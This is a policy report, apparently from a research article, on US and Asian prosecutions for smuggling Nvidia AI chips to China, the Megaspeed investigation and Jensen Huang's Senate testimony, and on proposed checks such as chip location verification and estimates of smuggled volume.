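The first two figures suggest that Hsu's buyers paid for nearly everything in advance. The $160 million in the headlines is the value of everything he exported or tried to export. Ganjei said agents had kept about $100 million worth of those goods in the country.

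The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison. It is unclear whether the hearing took place that day. His plea agreement includes a warning that he could also lose his citizenship and be deported, according to CyberScoop.

The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes two more defendants, both allegedly tied to a Hong Kong logistics company that had also sent money to Hsu.

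Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, allegedly got his chips through straw purchasers, people who buy on behalf of a hidden customer. The purchasers said the chips were for users in the United States or in countries where no license was necessary. Workers in US warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for SANDKYAN, a company that doesn't exist. The export papers listed the goods as generic computer parts. On 12 May 2025 an undercover agent watched the relabeling at a warehouse in New Jersey, and the next day agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment. One worker said the instructions came through an encrypted group chat and the pay was in cash.

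Benlin Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large IT company in Beijing. He allegedly helped find people to inspect the relabeled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After agents detained some of the goods, he allegedly led discussions about what story his company could tell to get them back. Gong faces up to 10 years in prison and Yuan up to 20. The Department reported in December 2025 that both men were in custody.

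### 750 servers for Thailand

Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta allegedly tried to buy servers in the name of Thai companies and send them to China, but the chips never left the seller. English ordered 750 servers from a Californian company in October 2023 for about $170 million, and 600 of them contained chips that required a license for export to China. He signed a certificate saying the servers weren't going to China, and in January 2024 he paid over $20 million of the price.

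When the seller began its compliance review, English asked it to copy Zheng and Kelly into the emails. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the list. In February the chipmaker tried to verify the Thai user and couldn't. The sale fell through, and so did another order for 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company.

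The Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged* quotes some of the defendants' messages. Kelly drafted an invitation to new partners that mentioned customers in China, "a banned country for distribution", and promised millions of dollars in profit per order. Zheng told him to leave out China and added, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence" against them.

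Prosecutors filed the charges in March 2026, two years after the first deal collapsed. What happened to the $20 million isn't public.

### The Supermicro case

The largest case involves Supermicro, a Californian company that builds AI servers. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and was a board member and senior vice president;
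- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office;
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The indictment refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer". Supermicro identified itself as the manufacturer that day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it is not a defendant.

According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly had executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order the servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States, shipped to Supermicro's site in Taiwan and delivered from there to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.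 According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, the intermediary was in Thailand and the recipient was Alibaba. Alibaba denies receiving the servers.

To hide the sales, the defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro servers. The replicas were meant to fool Supermicro's own auditors in August 2025 and later a Commerce Department inspector. Before the government inspection, the warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, which they moved to the replicas.

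People often confuse two figures from this case. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, were assembled in the United States and went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, gives the larger figure as the amount the defendants conspired to divert. An FBI official contributed to the confusion by saying in the Justice Department's announcement that they had conspired to sell "billions of dollars' worth" to buyers in China. The rest of the servers may also have gone there. The thousands of dummy servers suggest this, since dummies would be needed only to replace servers that had left the warehouse, but the Department hasn't given a figure for the rest.

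The three defendants are in very different positions:

- **Sun** first pleaded not guilty. In October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiring to obstruct justice, and the court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027.
- **Liaw** pleaded not guilty on 1 April, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported, and is free on a $5 million bond. The court moved his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, as Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, explains. The company's documents might help his defence.
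- **Chang** is a fugitive.

Supermicro ended its contract with Sun and cut ties with the other two. In August 2026 it said it had disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development after an internal investigation, and dismissed some of them, according to Fortune (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, has also subpoenaed the company.

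### Greg Lui

On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, 38, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. The Justice Department accuses him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). An FBI official said the Chinese government was the buyer.

NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024. The servers contained Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Lui and others allegedly gave the manufacturers documents showing users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight forwarders send the servers on.

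The indictment details one order in which Lui bought 27 H100 servers from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The packing list showed the servers going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. The reason for the email is unclear, but it is probably among the prosecutors' best evidence.

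At about $281,000 per server, $300 million would buy a little over 1,000 servers, or around 8,500 H100s, which is four times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. Some of Lui's servers held the older A100, so the real mix was probably different.

Prosecutors asked the court to hold Lui without bail because he might flee. No plea had been reported by early December.

### Cases in Singapore and Taiwan

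Other governments have brought cases under their own laws. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the servers. Anthropic cited the case, worth about $390 million, in its defence of the AI Diffusion Rule. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone broke US law.

In September 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The B300 is newer and more powerful than any chip named in the American cases. Taiwanese investigators have also looked into shipments of Supermicro servers. They searched employees' homes and, by some accounts, company offices, though Supermicro says it gave investigators access voluntarily.

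### How the schemes worked

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same route in four federal cases, with shell companies and false paperwork along the way. With all six American cases side by side, the alleged schemes share most of these steps:

1. **A buyer.** Someone with a plausible company orders from an American seller. Janford and Hao Global were existing companies with no real business, while ALX was new. In the Supermicro case the buyer was a foreign company that could place billion-dollar orders, and the seller's own senior vice president allegedly helped it.
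2. **A false end user.** The buyer tells the seller that the chips are for a customer in the United States or Southeast Asia. Sometimes this takes a signed certificate, as in the Thai case, and sometimes a company that can't be found at its address.
3. **A transit country.** The chips fly to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Gong's case is the exception, because his chips were apparently being readied in New Jersey for shipment to China and Hong Kong.
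4. **Relabeling.** Gong's workers changed the names on the products. Hsu changed only the description in the shipping papers. Company-1's shipper allegedly used blank boxes, and moved the chips into them abroad, after they had passed US customs under their own name.
5. **Delivery.** A freight forwarder sends the boxes on to mainland China or Hong Kong. American officials see little of this stage.
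6. **Payment.** The money comes from China, often by a detour. Hsu's buyers paid through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. Earthmade received $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia.

Payment seems to be the hardest step to disguise. Exporters usually pay shipping companies, so $176 million paid by shipping companies to an exporter is difficult to explain. ALX's bank records also exposed it, because they showed no payments from the recipients listed on its shipping papers.

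The November 2026 license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand targets the third step, but smugglers might be able to exploit its exclusion for buyers headquartered in the United States. ALX, Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade were all American companies, and a smuggler could try to pass off a warehouse in Malaysia as the foreign branch of a similar company. BIS would then learn of the sale only from the supplier's monthly report.

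### Amounts bought, allegedly sent and proved

| Case and date announced | Bought or ordered | Allegedly reached China | Admitted in court | Last reported state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Total not given | Tens of millions of dollars | Probably one guilty plea | Probably one sentence, a year and a day |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | 400 A100s, ten H100 supercomputers, 50 H200s | 400 A100s | Nothing | Four people charged |
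| Hao Global, December 2025 | $160.8 million, including attempts | About $50 million | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Hsu and company pleaded guilty |
| Gong and Yuan, December 2025 | Total not given | Total not given; over $30 million seized | Nothing | Both charged |
| Thai orders, March 2026 | $170 million, then 500 more servers; neither sale completed | Nothing | Nothing | Three people charged |
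| Supermicro, March 2026 | About $2.5 billion | At least $510 million | Sun's part in the conspiracy | Liaw's trial due March 2027 |
| Greg Lui, October 2026 | Total not given | Over $300 million | Nothing | Charged |

The amounts that allegedly reached China add up to roughly $900 million. Nearly all of it comes from the Supermicro and Lui cases, neither of which has gone to trial. Hsu's is the only case in which a named defendant has admitted to a specific amount.

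### Who gets caught

Agents have taken 15 of the 16 defendants into custody at some point, all except Chang, who is from Taiwan. Most of the others lived in the United States. Zheng, who lives in Hong Kong, appeared before a judge in California the day after his arrest. Prosecutors in these cases haven't charged any of the Chinese buyers, whose money paid for the chips. They also haven't charged Company-1, whose executives allegedly helped prepare the false records, or Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company.

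This probably reflects where American police can make arrests more than who does the smuggling. Every case also involves an American seller or goods that passed through the United States, where BIS and customs officers have records to search. A smuggler in Kuala Lumpur who bought from an Asian server factory and never travelled to California would be much harder to catch. Even the $510 million in the Supermicro case covers only servers assembled in the United States.

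The defendants also left an unusual amount of evidence, including text messages, security footage and an email to a government official. More careful smugglers may be missing from these cases. The public also learns of the cases late. Lui's alleged shipments were two years in the past when agents arrested him, so the prosecutions of 2026 mostly cover the trade of 2023 to 2025.

After Lui's arrest, Nvidia said that smuggling is "a losing proposition" and that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions. Smuggling clearly was a losing proposition for Hsu. But a sentence of a year and a day is light compared with the millions in profit per order that Kelly allegedly promised, and one sentence isn't much to judge by. The sentences for Hsu and Sun will be a better test because their cases involve far more money.

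Companies have mostly paid penalties instead of facing trial. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over chip technology smuggled to China, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the money came from Applied Materials and Cadence, which sells chip design tools and agreed to pay $95 million. Neither case was about AI chips. No chipmaker or large server maker is a defendant in the six cases.

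BIS could still fine Supermicro. Prosecutors describe its compliance staff as victims of the deception, but BIS's rules attribute any employee's knowledge to the firm, and Liaw was a senior vice president. If a jury finds in 2027 that he knew where the servers were going, BIS could argue that his knowledge counts as Supermicro's, and it wouldn't have to prove that the company acted willfully.

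## Who checks where the chips go, and why do checks fail?

Prosecutors usually get involved years after the chips have left. Sellers, server makers, BIS inspectors and the governments of transit countries have a chance to notice a diversion earlier, but none of them can follow a chip along its whole route. The clearest example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that kept receiving Nvidia hardware while authorities in two countries were investigating it.

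### Sellers and server makers

A seller has to know enough about its customer to rule out a forbidden destination, and in May 2025 BIS published warning signs to look for. But Nvidia often deals only with a server maker, whose own customer may resell to someone neither Nvidia nor the server maker has heard of. A chip is also much harder to trace once it is inside a finished server, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains.

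Server makers try to restrict resale by contract. In November 2026 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte confirmed that it had built a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data center. It had shipped the rack legally to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had export permits and a signed agreement barring resale to restricted destinations. It used serial numbers to trace the rack to the customer, but only after the rack had turned up in China. Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation and says it will stop supplies if it confirms a breach.

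Companies can also send auditors. Nvidia asked Dell and Supermicro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to a report in The Information cited by Fortune (2025). A customer who knows the auditors are coming can prepare for them, as allegedly happened with dummy servers in the Supermicro case. Even an honest count shows only what was there on the day of the visit. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips from data centers in other countries. According to the report, workers took the servers apart and shipped them to China after server companies had inspected the sites. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) notes that the report relied on unnamed sources.

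### BIS's own inspectors

In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as promised. BIS makes some visits before it grants a license and others after delivery. Its officers have no police powers abroad and need the host government's cooperation. BIS has some leverage. Since October 2022, its policy has been to put a company on a list of unverified buyers if the host government holds up a check for 60 days, and to start moving the company to the Entity List after another 60.

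Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2024 and $235 million for 2026. Nvidia, with revenue of $115.8 billion a quarter, takes in $235 million in under five hours. The BIS budget pays for rule writing and license reviews as well as enforcement, and it covers all controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in the mid-2020s. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security found that just one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide that year, many of them by embassy staff or by agents sent from the United States.

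An inspector doesn't have to open every box, but does need to choose which ones to open. Suppose that a tenth of the servers in a warehouse are dummies. If the inspector opens 30 boxes at random, the chance of finding at least one dummy is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent

A small agency can do useful checks on very large stocks if the company and its government let the inspectors look where they like. An inspector learns almost nothing if the owner picks which 30 boxes to check.

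### Governments along the route

Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, but it is prosecuting a fraud case over Nvidia servers that has grown from three defendants to five people and six companies. The latest defendant, Shi Bingzhe, faces 41 charges over his companies' purchase of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

Singapore's police can't track a server once it crosses into Malaysia. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," law minister K Shanmugam said in March 2025 (CNA, *Probe on Nvidia exports*). He asked Malaysia and the United States for more information. In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the US had not supplied all the information Singapore had asked for in the Megaspeed investigation. The two governments were working out how the US could "do its own enforcement", according to The Straits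 Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

Malaysia lets companies import AI chips without a permit. *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that anyone sending high-performance US chips out of the country has needed one since July 2025. The Rakyat Post writes that the government admits it lacks specific laws against physical re-exports. This seems to conflict with the permit rule, unless the problem is enforcement. Either way, smugglers can avoid the permit by declaring the chips as something else. The trade minister has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, which suggests that his ministry can't identify the buyers from its own records.

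### How Megaspeed became a large customer

Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International, and split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, was its managing director from March to November of that year. (She is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.)

About three weeks after BIS announced the headquarters rule in October 2023, Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang to a newly formed Singapore company. Four days later, it became a certified Nvidia cloud partner, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running a data center, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then agreed to become its main customer, and lenders provided billions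 of dollars. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to company filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026).

Sellers shipped to Megaspeed without a license because on paper it was a Singaporean company. It would have matched several of the warning signs that BIS published in May 2025, such as first buying chips after October 2022 and then sharply increasing its purchases, but by then it had bought most of its chips.

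Much of the hardware came through Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. McGuire explains that companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a license because US rules don't restrict sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Aivres could then export the servers to Megaspeed, which counted as a Singaporean buyer.

US investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed violated export controls by sending chips on to China, and whether it is really a Chinese company. If it is, the headquarters rule required a license for every advanced chip it received, including those still in Malaysia. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed is owned and operated entirely outside China and has no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

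### Counting Megaspeed's chips

Between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 GPUs. Bloomberg calculated this from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. More than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell generation. If the same was true of the GPUs, Megaspeed had at least 68,000 Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand in Megaspeed's data centers. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and that nothing had gone to China, but it wouldn't say whether the chips stored there accounted for the rest.

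There is an innocent explanation for much of the gap. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. A company buying ahead of a deadline may well order more than it can install, and 68,000 Blackwells need about 120 megawatts to run. American officials found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center, according to an October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office.

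Other evidence is harder to explain this way:

- In 2026, at the FBI's request, Indonesian police searched premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, and no GPUs.
- Financing documents connect the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai to a facility associated with Alice Huang. They don't show that Megaspeed supplied it, and Gigabyte hasn't named its Malaysian customer.

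An unnamed Indonesian official alleged that most of Megaspeed's hardware passed through Indonesia and much of it went on to China, possibly by private jet, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The allegation is probably exaggerated. Jensen Huang has said that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so a private jet could carry very few complete ones, though bare chips weigh far less. Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that any of the hardware left his country.

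### Two investigations and a no-sell list

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, according to Business Today's summary of a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments.

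Singapore's police and customs had started their own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025. On 24 June BIS officials carried out an end-use check at the company with Alice Huang present, and Singapore police questioned her the same day and took her passport. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026), Singapore's home affairs ministry says it did not know of US interest in Megaspeed until then. If so, the two governments had been investigating the same company separately for four months.

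The no-sell listing didn't stop the supply. Between October 2025 and February 2026, more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware, mostly listed as containing Blackwells, reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to shipping records reviewed by The New York Times (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*). Nvidia hasn't explained the shipments. McGuire suggests they may have come from Aivres.

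Nvidia's list was voluntary, and Nvidia kept it private until November 2026. BIS had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so other suppliers had no official notice that anything was wrong. In principle, Nvidia could have warned its server makers or refused to supply those that kept selling to Megaspeed. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance, according to the Times.

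After the June 2025 check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the case moved to the Justice Department after an Nvidia executive contacted the Commerce Department about it. Congressional Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation. By early December 2026, prosecutors had charged neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang.

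### The blacklisting of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, 17 months after its inspection, BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said the Commerce Department still had to explain it.

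Policy on China seems to have held up new listings generally, so the delay may have had little to do with the evidence. BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June that the US had held off listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

McGuire also questioned how far the new listing reaches, because it lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain US technology. The footnote matters because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chip comes from, because its other rules already cover foreign-made AI chips. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports both positions. The dispute matters less for chips going to Singapore,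 Malaysia or Thailand, because a license requirement for them took effect on 19 November.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all inspected it and found no illegal transfers, according to Mint's *What is Megaspeed?*. But the ministry says it has never cleared Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Megaspeed also says that Alice Huang left in August 2025. On 12 November 2026 it said it had hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance, but it hasn't said how many chips it owns.

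Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over false declarations about the servers. They gave her a stern warning for understating her role at Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

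### What Huang told the Senate

Nvidia chief Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a complicated supply chain in which chips are smuggled through "our customers' customers' customer".

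Jensen Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. But he also described a failed check at Megaspeed's data centers, where servers often sat in boxes for weeks or months. At some point, Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

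That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's later public statements. In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion", and Nvidia said that Megaspeed's chips were where they were supposed to be. In the hearing he maintained that his statements had been truthful, because Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he said he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" but couldn't remember when he heard about the no-sell listing. He never reported his affair with Alice Huang to Nvidia's board or the government, so neither could consider it when Nvidia vouched for Megaspeed.

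It is also unclear who was in charge of compliance at Nvidia. Lawmakers said Huang had portrayed Teter as responsible for it, and that Teter told them he was not. McGuire calls the hearings evidence of "a massive compliance failure" at the least. He says they did not establish how many chips went to China or to Chinese shell companies, which he considers the most important question.

Nvidia announced these measures around the hearings:

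- a chief compliance officer who reports to Huang, and a vice president of global intelligence;
- a board committee on national security and export controls;
- continued visits to customers' sites after delivery;
- compulsory use of Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of chips, by cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about chip smuggling, but a person familiar with the matter said that the department doesn't regard the company as a target. The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to appear at a classified hearing on 9 December. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify under oath to the Senate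 Banking Committee in a closed session on 17 December.

### Can a chip prove where it is?

Location verification would let BIS check a chip without sending anyone to look at it. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. As in the test that BIS suggested in the AI Diffusion Rule, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

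distance from the server ≤ reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the border.

| Reply time | Chip is within | What this proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | It is in or near Singapore |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | It is not in mainland China |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | Very little, since Shanghai is about 3,800 km away |

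A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server that queried it, because a smuggler can delay a signal but can't speed it up. A relay in Johor that forwards the query to a chip in Shanghai doesn't help, since the signal still has to travel to Shanghai and back. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network congestion can cause the same delay. The method therefore needs servers fairly close to where the chips are supposed to be.

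If someone extracts a chip's secret key, an ordinary computer in Johor can reply in the chip's place. Extracting a key is difficult, and a smuggler would have to do it for every chip if each has its own key. Disconnecting the chips is much easier. A cluster in China can train models without contacting the server, and BIS would learn only that the chips had stopped replying. But if every chip had to check in regularly, investigators would notice missing replies within weeks, whereas most smuggling cases have come to light long after the shipments.

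Chips still in their boxes don't reply either, so the method could not have distinguished a Megaspeed warehouse full of unopened servers from one whose contents had gone to China. Inspectors would still have to open boxes, or BIS would have to set a deadline for installing the chips. A fast reply also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Johor that a company in Shenzhen rents over the internet would pass every time.

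Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Installation was optional at that point. Fleet Intelligence is compulsory for a limited group. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* describes it as a way for customers to verify their products for BIS audits. Megaspeed would have had to use it, but an American front company that buys servers and ships them abroad, as in several of the criminal cases, apparently would not.

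### The Chip Security Act

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill had support from both parties but had not become law by early December 2026. Its sponsors may get it into the annual defense bill, which already has a place for the AI Overwatch Act.

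In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It said that hackers could also use a secret way into a chip. This is a good argument against a remote kill switch, which some policymakers had suggested. The argument is weaker against location verification, which only needs the chip to sign a number and reply. Nvidia has adopted Fleet Intelligence, which suggests that it considers some form of location verification safe.

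The industry has a stronger argument about trust. China's internet regulator had already questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking and backdoors in the H20, and a tracking requirement in US law would give other foreign buyers a reason to ask the same questions. Nvidia can promise customers that its software does nothing beyond tracking, but Congress could require more functions later. The bill as introduced also directed the Commerce Department to study further security mechanisms.

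### Paying informers

Another way to find diverted chips is to pay people who report them. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed this in April 2025 in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. The bill, which has not become law, would give informers between 10 and 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud.

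Tips have already worked without rewards. An anonymous tip led Singapore's police to search 22 sites in February 2025 and charge the first three men in the server fraud case. Smuggling servers also involves many people, including warehouse workers, freight agents and accountants, any of whom might report it.

Rewards would come mainly from cases against large companies. A fine like the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 would earn an informer $30 million to $90 million, while a bankrupt shell company might yield nothing. The rewards would tempt an employee of a server maker or distributor more than a worker relabeling boxes for cash. Companies may object that employees would go straight to the government instead of the compliance department, but internal warnings are sometimes not enough. Megaspeed's supply continued for months after Nvidia's general counsel had blocked it.

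## How many chips have been smuggled into China?

Nobody knows, but the best public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.5 and an older A100 as about a third. The estimate covers chips that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nobody has published a comparable figure for 2026.

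### Why nobody has a count

The smugglers and their customers see the chips arrive, but Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit BIS's investigations inside China (Grunewald and Fist, 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the think tank CNAS). As of May 2024, BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on staff.

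American chip companies have sales records, but they face criminal penalties only for willful violations, so they have little reason to find out where their chips end up. Independent researchers could trace Western chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers collected the wreckage. Nobody collects similar evidence in China, where asking questions can also be dangerous.

Selling restricted American chips isn't illegal in China, so sellers advertise them. Researchers can therefore estimate how many chips Chinese dealers sell, as well as add up the chips that disappeared outside China. Epoch AI did both. The two totals should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer.

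### Counting the chips that disappeared

Epoch AI listed the alleged diversions of 2024 and 2025 from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The alleged diversions add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90 percent of them from two cases, Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000).

Both figures are high estimates. The Supermicro figure covers everything that Company-1 bought, not just the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say reached China, although according to the indictment most of the servers did go there. Epoch AI got its Megaspeed figure of 50,000 by subtracting the roughly 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia's staff cataloged from the 136,000 the company imported. Nvidia says it has identified "substantially" all the products Megaspeed received, and the US government has presented no evidence that any went to China, as Mint's *Nvidia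 share price slips 3%* reports. Counting only the $510 million worth of Supermicro servers and nothing for Megaspeed reduces the list's total from 282,000 to about 60,000.

Epoch AI allows for some of this. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then subtracts about another 20 percent to account for inaccurate reports.

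The last step has the largest effect. Most smuggling presumably goes unnoticed, so Epoch AI divides the result by the share it thinks has come to light. Its central guess is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (10 to 60 in a footnote). The guess is based partly on studies suggesting that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

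The resulting median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### How much depends on the detection rate

This simplified example is not Epoch AI's own calculation, but it uses the middle of the organisation's ranges:

total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

If three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the other reported chips reached China, and the reports are 80 percent accurate, the total is about 153,000 H100-equivalents.

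| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Estimated total |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% (as for tax evasion) | 612,000 |
| 33% (as for corporate fraud) | 464,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

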